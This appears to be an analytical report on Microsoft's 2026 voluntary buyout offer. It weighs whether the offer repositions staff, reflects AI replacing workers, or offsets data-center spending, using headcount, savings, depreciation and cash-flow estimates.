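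The offer is better suited to the aim of having engaged staff. Tsai quotes an anonymous former employee who resigned in June after eight years at Microsoft. This person blamed constant reorganizations and unsuitable work for a long unproductive spell, and had interviewed with other Microsoft teams without success. This is a single online comment, but it describes someone a buyout could help, because they were ready to leave and hard to place elsewhere in the company. However, this person left without a buyout, and Microsoft will be paying some of the people who accept in December to leave when they would have resigned soon anyway.

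### Expected and actual uptake

Microsoft bases its forecast of under 5% on similar programs at other companies. Hood gave staff a different reason in her October 28 quarterly memo, reported by Business Insider. She expected "very few people" to accept "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft", according to John. She was writing to people she presumably wants to keep, so the memo is weak evidence of why they would stay. A more convincing reason is that volunteers get no more than Microsoft's standard severance.

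Microsoft could want more employees to leave than it expects, so its low forecast doesn't establish its motive. It also has good reason to give a small number in public, because a large one would worry the employees it hopes to keep.

The terms are better evidence than the forecast. Microsoft had seen in the spring that a generous package could persuade about 30% of a long-serving group to leave, and it then offered a much larger group less. If it had wanted as many volunteers as possible, it would probably have paid more. However, a company willing to lay people off later loses little by trying a cheap offer first, because each volunteer costs it about as much as a layoff would. **The modest terms suggest that Microsoft did not plan a large reduction through buyouts, but they don't rule out a large reduction by other means.**

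No count of acceptances was public by December 5, and the offer was still open. Avier's timeline, which Ingham cites, gives employees until 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 9 to sign, slightly later than the deadline Bishop reported in October. They then have seven days to change their minds, so someone who signs on the last day could withdraw until December 16. The dates may differ outside the United States.

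On December 4, *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026) still gave only the forecast of fewer than 3,000 departures. Microsoft published the uptake of the spring program about a month after that offer closed, so it may publish the uptake of the later program in early 2027.

### Hiring during the layoffs

Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that he does not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing. He pointed to Microsoft's headcount, which rose from about 144,000 in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024. It is now close to 220,000, even though the company has announced about 20,000 layoffs since 2024. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," Phillips said.

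His total matches the roughly 15,000 layoffs of 2025 plus the 4,800 of July 2026. The table uses the layoffs and the changes in headcount to estimate how many people Microsoft hired, minus those who resigned or retired.

| Period | Main announced layoffs | Change in headcount | Hires minus resignations and retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 10,000 | +84,000 | About 94,000 |
| 2024 to June 2025 | 6,000 | About 0 | About 6,000 |
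| July 2025 to June 2026 | 9,000 | −5,000 | About 4,000 |

The last column is approximate, because the table leaves out smaller rounds of layoffs and people can stay on the payroll for weeks after an announcement. Phillips is still clearly right that hiring continued, but it slowed sharply, from an average of about 19,000 a year before 2024 to between 4,000 and 6,000 a year since.

If Microsoft were only exchanging some kinds of workers for others, its headcount would stay level. It stayed level in the first year after 2024, then fell, and in April Hood forecast a further fall for fiscal 2027. This casts some doubt on the claim that the offer is not about the size of the workforce, although a decline of 2% a year is much smaller than the collapse some headlines implied.

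Revenue meanwhile rose 18% in fiscal 2026, which raised revenue per employee. Millward reports that the investment bank KeyBanc puts that figure at $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million a year earlier. Microsoft's own revenue and headcount give about $1.2 million for the earlier year, so the increase was smaller than KeyBanc says, but still about a fifth. KeyBanc attributes the exit offer to Microsoft's efforts to preserve its margins as infrastructure costs rise. Phillips and KeyBanc are looking at much the same record, but he emphasizes that the workforce has barely shrunk, while the bank emphasizes how much the business has grown without a larger workforce.

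Total headcount doesn't show which jobs Microsoft cut and which it filled, so it can't establish whether the company is moving staff toward its priorities. The July layoffs in the commercial business are a clearer case, because Microsoft cut some jobs there while emphasizing others. RCPmag (2026) reports that the layoffs built on the launch of Microsoft Frontier Company, a new business that helps customers adopt AI, and on a plan to place engineering experts alongside those customers.

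### Which teams received the offer

Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams. The best available list comes from a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. According to John, Bloomberg reported a similar one. A Microsoft spokesperson said some data-center staff are ineligible. If Microsoft is trying to move people toward its priorities, we would expect it to withhold the buyout from teams whose work is growing or essential and offer it to others.

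| Team | Received the offer? | Does this fit the stated aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial business | No | Yes, sales to businesses are growing fast |
| Security | No | Yes, customers depend on it |
| Data centers | Some staff excluded | Yes, Microsoft is short of computing power |
| Windows and Devices | Yes | Yes, revenue is falling |
| Xbox | Yes | Yes, it is already shrinking |
| Finance and human resources | Yes | Plausibly, as they are support functions |
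| Copilot and AI experiences | Yes | Not obviously |

The exclusions fit this explanation well. Azure revenue grew 48% in the September quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. The company also had $677 billion of business under contract that it had not yet recorded as revenue, 73% more than a year earlier. It needs people to build the data centers and serve the customers for those contracts. Coleman wrote that participation depended partly on "customer commitments".

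But the same exclusions would make sense if Microsoft were cutting staff to help pay for AI, because it would still want to keep the employees who bring in revenue and get new data centers running. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence for Microsoft's explanation over the cost explanation.

Microsoft's explanation is hardest to apply to Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold with its office software, has more than 30 million paid seats, and Microsoft is not winding it down. The team's leaders may have included it because they want different skills and would refill many of the vacancies, or because they think they need fewer people. The head of each business decided whether to take part, so the list may reflect several managers' separate judgments more than one company-wide plan.

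Including a team in a voluntary offer is also a weaker signal than laying off part of it. If uptake is below 5%, a team of 1,000 would lose fewer than 50 people, which a growing team can usually replace. Managers could accept that loss to let unhappy employees leave. Excluding a team is more revealing, because it suggests that managers consider even a small, unplanned loss too risky. On this reading, the list tells us more about which staff Microsoft most wants to keep than about which it wants to lose.

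### Falling sales in Windows and Xbox

Weak sales, rather than a plan to reposition staff or pay for data centers, could explain part of the list. In the September quarter, revenue from Windows OEM and Devices fell 22% from a year earlier. This line includes what PC makers pay to install Windows on new machines and sales of Microsoft's own hardware. Revenue from Xbox content and services fell 2%.

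Xbox has struggled for longer than one quarter. Sharma said in July that years of heavy investment in games, the Game Pass subscription service and expansion to other platforms had not produced growth as quickly as Microsoft expected, according to Fox Business. Four game studios were to move to new owners or managers.

The head of Xbox planned about 3,200 job cuts for the fiscal year, and roughly 1,300 were still to come when her staff received the exit offer. If volunteers count toward that total, each one means one fewer layoff. The offer at Xbox therefore looks like a gentler way to make cuts that were already planned.

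Weak sales can't explain the offer as a whole. Windows and Xbox belong to the Devices and Consumer segment, which brought in $15.5 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of Microsoft's revenue. The segment's revenue fell only 3%, partly because search and advertising grew, while revenue in the rest of the company grew 25%. Falling sales also don't explain the offers to staff in Copilot, finance and human resources.

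Nor are weak Windows sales entirely separate from AI. Dearer memory has pushed up the price of PCs and hurt sales, and demand from AI data centers is part of the reason memory has become dearer. When PC makers sell fewer machines, they buy fewer copies of Windows. **AI spending may therefore have reduced Microsoft's need for Windows staff through the PC market, without anyone at the company trading salaries for chips.**

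It is unclear how much of the 22% fall comes from memory prices. Microsoft could not have avoided much of the damage by spending less on its own data centers, because other companies are buying memory for theirs too. The PC market therefore links the buyouts to the whole industry's AI spending, and only loosely to Microsoft's $175 billion.

### Whether more layoffs could follow

Microsoft's stated aim does not rule out compulsory job cuts, because the company has used nearly the same reasoning to justify them. When Coleman announced the 4,800 layoffs in July, she wrote that Microsoft was acting "as we focus our people, investments, and energy on the priorities" that would keep it competitive. The same aim led to layoffs in July and a voluntary offer in October, and it could lead to either again.

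Supportive language doesn't show why a company is offering buyouts either. In April, Coleman hoped the retirement program would let people leave "on their own terms, with generous company support". An interviewee told Fortune (2026) at the time that employers offering buyouts may have staff who are "doing jobs they need, maybe at prices that are too high". That suggests a motive between repositioning and downsizing, where the employer keeps the job but fills it with someone paid less. This motive fits the spring program better than the October offer, which has no minimum length of service, because longer-serving staff tend to be paid more.

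Windows Central reports that the spring retirements reduced the number of layoffs in July. This implies that Microsoft wanted a larger reduction than the July layoffs alone, at least in some teams, and that voluntary retirements made up part of it. The October offer could work in the same way. Malinga (2026), in *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option*, describes it as letting business units adjust their staffing "without relying exclusively on compulsory redundancies", so some compulsory redundancies remain possible.

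How Microsoft handles the vacancies will be more informative than how many employees accept the offer. The July layoffs would have cut its headcount from 223,000 to about 218,000, and 3,000 acceptances would take it to about 215,000 before any other hiring or departures. If the next annual headcount, for June 2027, is well above 215,000, that would support Microsoft's explanation, especially if the new jobs are in the teams it excluded from the offer, while a headcount at or below that level would mean the company had let its workforce shrink.

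## The view that AI and equipment are taking the place of workers

Some observers think Microsoft now needs fewer people, regardless of what its data centers cost. Revenue per employee has risen by about two-thirds since 2022, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, now cites a team of 11 developers as a model. But revenue per employee can rise without AI doing anyone's job, and Microsoft's workforce stopped growing before AI tools could do much of the company's work.

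### How substitution differs from budget pressure

According to the budget view, Microsoft still needs the work done but wants to spend less on it. For instance, Ellison cites analysts in *Microsoft Cut 4,800 Jobs While Spending $190B on AI* who say that staff cuts fund the company's AI spending. If the analysts are right, the teams that lost people in July have as much work to do as before.

On the substitution view, Microsoft needs fewer people to do its work. This could happen because AI automates tasks, as when an agent writes software that an engineer would otherwise have written. It could also happen because Microsoft expands a business that uses little labor. When Azure rents out another building full of chips, revenue rises far more than staff numbers do. Microsoft has then grown by buying equipment instead of hiring, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's tasks.

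| Explanation | Which jobs go | Does Microsoft refill them? | What happens if AI spending slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget pressure | Costly or less urgent ones, whether or not AI can do the work | Often, perhaps later or at lower pay | Hiring recovers slowly, because depreciation on installed servers continues |
| Automation | Those made up largely of tasks AI can do, such as coding and customer support | Rarely, or with people who have different skills | The jobs do not return as long as the tools keep working |
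| Growth from equipment | Mostly those in businesses that are not growing | Rarely, because growth elsewhere needs few people | Revenue growth slows, which gives Microsoft no new reason to hire |

A tight budget also gives managers a reason to automate, so more than one explanation can be true of the same team.

The October offer is a poor test of these predictions because employees decide whether to leave. The choice of teams is a little more informative. Automation could explain why Microsoft included finance and human resources, which handle a lot of routine paperwork. It could also explain the puzzling inclusion of Copilot, whose developers are probably among the company's heaviest users of AI agents. But Microsoft left out security engineers, who also write software.

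### Revenue and equipment per employee

John reports that some economists see the buyout offer as part of a shift across the big technology companies toward fewer workers and more equipment. Their claim is about how these companies will grow over many years, so it is compatible with Phillips's view that this offer is not a plan for major downsizing.

Microsoft's accounts show a large shift of this kind. The table's figures through fiscal 2025 come from Microsoft's filings, as reported in HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. For fiscal 2026, the revenue figure comes from the American investor Rattner (2026), and the equipment spending figure comes from Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*.

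| Fiscal year | Revenue | Employees in June | Revenue per employee | Cash spent on property and equipment, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $198.3 billion | 221,000 | $0.90 million | $108,000 |
| 2023 | $211.9 billion | 221,000 | $0.96 million | $127,000 |
| 2024 | $245.1 billion | 228,000 | $1.08 million | $195,000 |
| 2025 | $281.7 billion | 228,000 | $1.24 million | $283,000 |
| 2026 | $332 billion | 223,000 | $1.49 million | $520,000 |

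Spending on property and equipment grew much faster than revenue, from 12% of revenue in fiscal 2022 to 35% in fiscal 2026.

Revenue can grow faster than staff even when existing employees' work doesn't change, so the growth in revenue without growth in staff that Rattner presents as a sign of AI's impact on the labor market doesn't establish that impact. Suppose a company with 100 employees and $100 million in revenue opens a data center that brings in another $20 million a year and needs two more people to run it. Revenue per employee rises from $1 million to about $1.18 million, though the original 100 employees do the same work as before.

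Higher prices would also raise the ratio, and so would handing work to outside firms, whose staff don't count as Microsoft employees. Dexerto's *Microsoft wants to go through an “AI transformation”* reported after the July 2025 layoffs that Microsoft was relying more on third-party representatives.

The timing is a further problem for automation. Microsoft had 221,000 employees in both June 2022 and June 2023. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, launched in June 2022 and at that stage only suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. **AI can hardly be the reason that Microsoft's headcount stopped growing, although it may be part of the reason that growth has not resumed.**

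The pandemic hiring boom is a likelier cause of the original halt. Microsoft added 58,000 people in the two years to June 2022, according to Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft is making room for machines*. Azhar doubts that the boom still matters, since the company has laid off 25,000 people since 2023 and the exit offer doesn't single out those hired during the boom. That seems fair for 2026, but it doesn't rule out the boom as the cause of the halt in 2023.

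Azhar also rejects the idea that Microsoft must cut staff to pay for data centers, and answers "not-yet" to the idea that AI has already made those workers unnecessary. Azhar sees the buyout as a bet that Microsoft can become far more productive, because offering a quarter of the staff a paid exit takes great confidence in how lean the company can be. But Microsoft expects to lose only a little over 1% of its staff, which weakens the argument because it could do that without great faith in AI.

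### What Microsoft's executives have said

Microsoft's executives have boasted about the labor AI saves but have mostly given other reasons for job cuts. In 2025, Julia Liuson, who ran the developer division, told staff in a memo that using AI was "no longer optional", according to The Verge Today. In the same week as a round of layoffs, Judson Althoff, the chief commercial officer, said AI had saved more than $500 million in a year in Microsoft's call centers. Dexerto reported that AI tools were writing 30% of the company's code.

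Microsoft explained the 2025 cuts differently. Shortly before the May layoffs, Hood said that the company was "reducing layers with fewer managers" (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years*). Companies commonly reorganize this way, with or without AI. In July, Nadella sent staff a memo about cutting jobs at a time of record profits (Fortune, 2025). He accurately described headcount as "relatively unchanged".

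Coleman wrote in a July 2026 memo that the 4,800 roles were "not being replaced by AI", but also acknowledged that "some of the tasks we do every day can now be automated". These statements can both be true. If AI saves each of ten engineers a tenth of their time, nine can do the work of ten, even though no AI system has taken over the tenth engineer's role. Coleman's denial is therefore narrower than it sounds. The spokesperson's statement in October that AI is not driving the buyouts is broader, and harder to reconcile with what Nadella said a few weeks later.

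In an interview published on November 16, Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer who hosts the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked Nadella whether the exit offer would lead to layoffs. According to *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026), Nadella did not answer directly but said he could not promise that everything would stay the same. Arshad reports that he wanted Microsoft's 200,000 people to flourish and even grow in number, but said they would "have to be configured in different ways".

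According to Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), Nadella also said that jobs in systems, infrastructure and AI models are expanding and that the squeeze on junior hiring is transitional. If he is right, automation at Microsoft will change the mix of jobs more than it reduces their number. Its effects would also appear first in jobs that Microsoft never advertises, which a buyout offer to existing staff doesn't reflect.

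Two days later, at a *New York Times* conference, Nadella described the 11 developers behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office software. They direct other AI agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product," he said.

The Cowork team shows that a small group can build a new product this way. It is weak evidence that the Windows team could do the same, because Windows has decades of old code and customers who depend on it. Nadella's example also omits how many developers the product would have needed before, and it doesn't count the people who sell, secure and support it.

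Microsoft sells AI tools, so its executives have a reason to exaggerate the savings to customers. They also have a reason to play down the savings to employees. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella considers AI already capable enough for much office work, a view that also helps Microsoft sell its tools. His remarks are still decent evidence of how he wants Microsoft to be organized in a few years, but weaker evidence of why it made an offer in October that it expects few people to accept.

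### How much labor coding tools save

AI is further along in software than in most other work, so automation should be easiest to find there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

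| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that producing more mostly requires both.

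A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Let C be the amount of code, R the amount of human review, and Q the finished software, with code and review given equal weight:

Q = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C and R both start at 1, then Q is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises Q to only 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26.

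This counts against the idea that AI has made most developers unnecessary, but a 30% gain is still large. A team whose members each ship 30% more could produce its old output with 23% fewer people. Whether a company cuts the team or ships more software depends on how much more software it can sell. The study gives some support to the substitution view, because the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose but their total use did not.

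A saving of that size among Microsoft's developers could easily account for the departures it expects from the exit offer. But evidence is lacking that Microsoft has used the time saved to shrink its teams. The study doesn't provide it, because it leaves out enterprise and internal software, a large part of what Microsoft makes. Reviewing a change to a program that banks and hospitals rely on probably takes longer than reviewing one to a small public project, so the gain at Microsoft may be lower. On the other hand, coding agents have improved since the study came out in May 2026.

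### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Outside software, the evidence depends more on what employers say, and companies may cite AI to excuse ordinary cost cutting. Managers look better when they say they are adopting a new technology than when they admit to falling sales or past overhiring. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, argues that people too often blame AI for slow wage growth when the real cause is the power of employers. If companies also blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause, their statements overstate the job losses from AI.

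Other companies may prefer not to admit that AI is replacing staff, so their statements can also hide its effect. A buyout makes that effect even harder to see, because employees who accept it leave by choice and the company does not have to explain why it eliminated their jobs.

The charge that Microsoft is using AI as an excuse fits Nadella's remarks better than the company's official statements, which deny that AI is the cause of the buyouts. Nadella told Orosz that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about transforming itself, and that people who felt stuck could leave. But the offer also went to staff in Windows and Xbox, where revenue is falling. Describing departures there as part of an AI transformation makes them sound more like progress than they may be.

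## What the buyouts could save, set against the AI spending

The buyouts will probably save Microsoft less than $1 billion a year, far too little to pay for its data centers. Even if all 60,000 eligible employees accepted, the savings would probably be less than the yearly depreciation on what Microsoft is buying in 2026. But several rounds of cuts in one year can noticeably raise the operating margin, because one percentage point of margin is only about $3.7 billion a year at Microsoft's current revenue.

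Microsoft has not said how much it expects the buyouts to save. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the company's published accounts and an assumed cost per employee, so they show only the rough size of the savings.

### Savings at different levels of uptake

Suppose each person who leaves costs Microsoft $250,000 a year in salary, bonuses, stock, benefits and payroll taxes. The table multiplies this by the number of departures, without subtracting the cost of severance or replacements, and compares the result with Microsoft's July forecast of capital spending for 2026.

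| Uptake | Departures | Savings per year | Share of $175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,800 | $0.45 billion | 0.3% |
| 5% | 3,000 | $0.75 billion | 0.4% |
| 30% | 18,000 | $4.5 billion | 2.6% |

The first two rows are the realistic ones because Microsoft expects uptake below 5%. The last row is an extreme case that uses the spring program's uptake.

At 5% uptake, the buyouts would save about $750 million over a full year, enough to cover about a day and a half of Microsoft's capex. The late deliveries that lowered the 2026 forecast in October moved nearly seven times as much, $5 billion, out of the year. If Microsoft had only needed the cash, it could have postponed 0.4% of its capex and had the money in 2026, whereas the buyouts save nothing until January.

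### What an employee costs

The assumed $250,000 is hard to check because Microsoft doesn't publish its total pay bill, but *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for fiscal 2026, gives enough detail to set an upper limit. Microsoft spent $35.6 billion on research and development that year and had 77,000 people working in it at year-end, or about $462,000 per person. That spending also includes AI training, outside contractors and depreciation on research equipment, so the average researcher or engineer must cost less.

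The same calculation gives higher ceilings for other staff, roughly $560,000 for sales and marketing (excluding advertising) and $570,000 for administration. These ceilings are less informative because they include costs, such as trade shows and legal fees, that have little to do with pay.

The true average cost of people who accept the offer could be well above or below $250,000. The offer can cover both senior engineers in the United States, who probably cost more, and junior employees in India, who probably cost much less. The next table shows a lower and a higher case.

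| Cost per employee | 1,800 departures | 3,000 departures | 18,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.27 billion | $0.45 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $250,000 | $0.45 billion | $0.75 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $400,000 | $0.72 billion | $1.2 billion | $7.2 billion |

The higher case is close to the research ceiling. It would be right only if computing and other non-staff costs took up little of the research budget, or if the volunteers were unusually senior. Even then, 3,000 departures would save only 0.7% of $175 billion, so a better pay estimate would not change the conclusion about funding the data centers.

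Part of the saving is also not cash. Stock awards cost Microsoft $12.4 billion in fiscal 2026, an average of about $56,000 per employee. They reduce profit, but Microsoft doesn't pay them in cash as it does salaries. Excluding $56,000 per employee, 3,000 departures would save about $0.58 billion in cash, out of a total saving of $0.75 billion.

Better data should come with the annual report for fiscal 2028, when a new US accounting rule will require Microsoft to show how much of each type of expense is employee compensation.

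### Setting the savings against depreciation

Savings on pay recur every year, so for profit the fairer comparison is with yearly depreciation, not with the full $175 billion.

| Assets | Amount | Assumed life | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived (three-quarters) | $131 billion | 6 years | $21.9 billion |
| Long-lived (one-quarter) | $44 billion | 25 years | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $175 billion | | About $24 billion |

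The savings look larger against depreciation of $24 billion a year. At $250,000 per employee, they would offset about 2% of it at 3% uptake, 3% at 5% uptake, and 19% at 30% uptake.

The three-quarters share is for the September quarter alone. The share for all of 2026 is probably a little over 70%, which would lower the depreciation to about $23 billion.

The assumed lives of the assets matter more. Microsoft depreciates servers and network equipment over at most six years. If the average were four years, depreciation would be about $35 billion, and 3,000 departures would offset only 2% of it. Microsoft doesn't depreciate land, which lowers the estimate slightly. On balance, $24 billion is more likely too low than too high for the yearly cost of the new assets, especially since it leaves out electricity, repairs and rent on operating leases.

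But it is not a forecast of how much depreciation will rise in any one year, because some of the equipment isn't in use yet and some replaces older servers that Microsoft has finished writing off. Reported depreciation rose from $22.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Savings of $0.75 billion would have offset about 6% of that $12.3 billion increase.

To offset the $24 billion of depreciation on a single year's capex through pay alone, Microsoft would have to cut 96,000 employees who each cost $250,000 a year, or 43% of its workforce. That is more than everyone in research, development and administration combined. If all 60,000 eligible employees accepted the buyout, the savings would be $15 billion a year, less than two-thirds of that depreciation. At $400,000 each, their departure would save just enough to cover it.

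Microsoft could also offset the cost of its equipment by getting more use out of it. A gain of about 3% would be worth roughly as much as 3,000 departures. Such gains are realistic, since Nadella said in July that Microsoft had nearly halved the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them to work in its largest regions. Hood added that efficiency gains quickly become revenue while demand exceeds supply.

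### Severance, replacements and people who would have left anyway

The estimates so far overstate the savings because they don't subtract severance, the pay for some jobs that Microsoft will refill, or the pay of some volunteers who would have resigned or retired without a buyout.

The table includes a rough allowance for each, based on the assumptions that a fifth of the volunteers would have left around the same time anyway, that Microsoft refills a third of the remaining jobs at the same cost, and that severance averages $80,000 per person.

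| | 3% uptake | 5% uptake | 30% uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings before deductions | $450 million | $750 million | $4,500 million |
| People who would have left anyway | −$90 million | −$150 million | −$900 million |
| Replacements | −$120 million | −$200 million | −$1,200 million |
| **Yearly savings after these deductions** | **$240 million** | **$400 million** | **$2,400 million** |
| Severance, paid once | −$144 million | −$240 million | −$1,440 million |
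| **Savings in the first year** | **$96 million** | **$160 million** | **$960 million** |

At 5% uptake, Microsoft would save $160 million in the first year and $400 million in the second. That $400 million is less than 2% of the estimated depreciation. The savings would then shrink each year, because more of the volunteers would have left by then anyway.

The severance figure is well above the eight weeks' pay that Herrera gives as the US minimum, and well below the likely cost per person of the spring program. The other two assumptions are guesses. A fifth may be too low an estimate of the share who would have left anyway, because a modest offer appeals most to people who were already close to leaving. *Satya Nadella's Microsoft Offered 60,000 Employees a Buyout* (Liverance, 2026) gives the example of a 57-year-old with $1 million in a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, who could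 withdraw money early without a penalty after leaving. Such a person might well have retired within a year or two.

If Microsoft refilled every job at the same pay, it would save nothing on salaries and would still have to pay for severance and for training the new employees. That would fit its stated aim of putting the right talent in the right places, but it wouldn't help pay for data centers.

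When voluntary departures replace planned layoffs, as they may at Xbox, the buyouts add little to either costs or savings, because Microsoft was going to cut those jobs anyway.

### What the spring program cost

The voluntary retirement program is the closest real example, although its terms were much more generous. GeekWire reports that it offered up to nine months of base pay, up to five years of healthcare and continued stock vesting. According to TechRepublic, most participants would receive six extra months of vesting, and those with more than 24 years of service would receive up to a year.

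Microsoft forecast that the program would cost $900 million, which GeekWire notes is roughly one day of revenue. Microsoft expected to record $550 million of that in operating expenses and $350 million in cost of revenue. Savings from departures will be split similarly, so only part of them will appear in operating expenses.

Microsoft did not disclose the actual cost of the retirement program. In its July results, Microsoft (2026) listed "lower-than-expected expenses" for the program alongside a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in the AI company Anthropic, and charges for severance and write-downs at Xbox. Together these items added $0.27 to earnings per share, or about $2.0 billion after tax. The Anthropic gain alone would have added about $2.6 billion at Microsoft's usual tax rate. If there were no other large items, the Xbox charges must have exceeded the retirement program's savings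 against forecast by about $0.7 billion before tax.

The forecast is also a poor guide to the cost per person. GeekWire notes that it depended on how many employees Microsoft assumed would accept, which the company had not disclosed. If Microsoft had budgeted for half of the 8,750 eligible employees to accept, the $900 million would have come to about $206,000 each, and the roughly 3,000 who accepted would have cost about $620 million.

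At $250,000 a year each, those 3,000 retirements save $750 million a year before paying any replacements. The program would pay for itself in about 10 months if it cost $620 million, and in a little over 14 months if it cost the full $900 million. Long-serving employees tend to earn more than average, which would shorten the payback period, but many were also approaching retirement, which would limit the total savings. If the typical volunteer would otherwise have stayed three more years, the program would save about $2.3 billion, minus its cost and the pay of any replacements. That is a good return on severance, but only a little over 1% of one year's capex.

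### The year's job cuts taken together

The October offer is one of several reductions in 2026, so their combined savings are a better test of whether Microsoft is cutting staff to protect its profits.

| Reduction | People | Savings per year at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary retirement program | About 3,000 | $0.75 billion |
| July layoffs | 4,800 | $1.2 billion |
| Later Xbox cuts | About 270 | $0.07 billion |
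| October offer at 5% uptake | 3,000 | $0.75 billion |
| Total | About 11,000 | About $2.8 billion |

The total savings from a year of cuts would equal 1.6% of the $175 billion, so they would make almost no difference to how Microsoft pays for its data centers. They would offset about 12% of the estimated depreciation.

The effect on the operating margin is easier to notice. Microsoft had revenue of $92.3 billion in the September quarter, or about $369 billion at a yearly rate. Savings of $2.8 billion would add about three-quarters of a percentage point to the margin if Microsoft refilled none of the jobs. The October offer alone would add 0.2 points.

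For fiscal 2027, the combined effect would be closer to 0.6 points before severance, because the October volunteers stay on the payroll for half of that year. Without the job cuts, the decline in the margin could plausibly have exceeded the one-point limit in Hood's July forecast. **A series of cuts that pays for almost none of the equipment could still decide whether Microsoft meets its margin forecast.**

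This is the best version of the cost explanation, but it depends on the cuts lasting, and Microsoft's recent record suggests many don't. Its headcount fell by only 5,000 in fiscal 2026, despite 9,000 layoffs at the start of the year. At $250,000 per employee, that reduction saves $1.25 billion a year, about a tenth of the increase in depreciation over the same period. The savings from 11,000 departures in 2026 could shrink in the same way.

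The small size of the savings is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the buyouts fund the data centers, but weak evidence about whether Microsoft wanted to save money. Companies often pursue savings that are tiny beside their largest investments, because different managers control different budgets. A saving of $750 million would roughly equal the entire $733 million increase in Microsoft's general and administrative expenses in fiscal 2026. Even a share of that could matter a great deal to the head of finance or human resources, though it would be very small compared with the data-center budget.

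If Microsoft is protecting its margin by holding down staff costs, it probably saves more by limiting hiring than by offering buyouts. Had its workforce grown by 5% in fiscal 2026 instead of shrinking by 2%, it would have employed about 16,400 more people at the end of June. At the same assumed cost per employee, they would have added $4.1 billion a year to expenses, more than five times what Microsoft could save from 3,000 voluntary departures.

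## Whether Microsoft can afford the spending, and how investors judge it

Microsoft can afford its data centers without the savings from the buyouts. In the quarter to September 2026, its business brought in enough cash to pay for new equipment and return $10.2 billion to shareholders, with several billion dollars left over. When Microsoft asked lenders for $25 billion at the end of October, they offered more than four times that. But its cash surplus is shrinking, and at least about a third of its contracted future revenue depends on one customer, OpenAI. Investors care a great deal about both problems but show little sign of caring about the buyouts.

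### Cash from operations and cash spent on equipment

Microsoft's profits are growing quickly. In the September quarter, it had revenue of $92.3 billion and operating income of $45.9 billion, 21% more than a year earlier. Azure revenue grew 48%. Net income rose 32% to $36.6 billion, partly because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reduced the previous year's figure by $3.1 billion. Excluding the effect of OpenAI in both years, net income rose 18%.

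Microsoft's ability to pay for its equipment depends more on cash than on profit, so free cash flow is the better test. The table's June figures come from Microsoft's July earnings call. The September 2026 figures come from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, and the September 2025 figures come from a similar summary by VectorShift.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Cash paid for property and equipment | Free cash flow |
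|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $45.1 billion | $19.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $55.4 billion | $35.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

From one September quarter to the next, cash from operations grew by $12.9 billion, but payments for property and equipment roughly doubled, growing by $20 billion. Free cash flow therefore fell 28%. In the June quarter, it was down 23% from a year earlier.

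Microsoft paid shareholders $10.2 billion of the latest quarter's $18.6 billion in free cash flow through dividends and share repurchases, leaving $8.4 billion. The actual surplus was smaller because free cash flow does not subtract the part of finance-lease payments that counts as repaying debt. Even so, a company that badly needed cash could suspend share repurchases before paying employees to leave. The quarter's shareholder payments were nearly 14 times what 3,000 volunteers would cost in a year at $250,000 each.

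Hood forecast in July, and again in October, that free cash flow would stay positive in fiscal 2027. It was $18.6 billion in the first quarter, so the year would be negative only if the other three quarters had a combined outflow of more than that. A single quarter could still turn negative, because she expects capex to exceed $50 billion in the December quarter and to accelerate after that.

The trend can't continue for long. If cash from operations and payments for equipment both grew for another year at the past year's rates, Microsoft would bring in about $75 billion in the September quarter of 2027 and pay out about $80 billion. This extrapolation is not a forecast, since Microsoft could slow its purchases well before then, but it shows why the finance department of a very rich company might be watching costs. The buyouts would hardly help close that gap, since 3,000 departures would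 save less than $200 million a quarter.

### Microsoft's position compared with Alphabet and Meta

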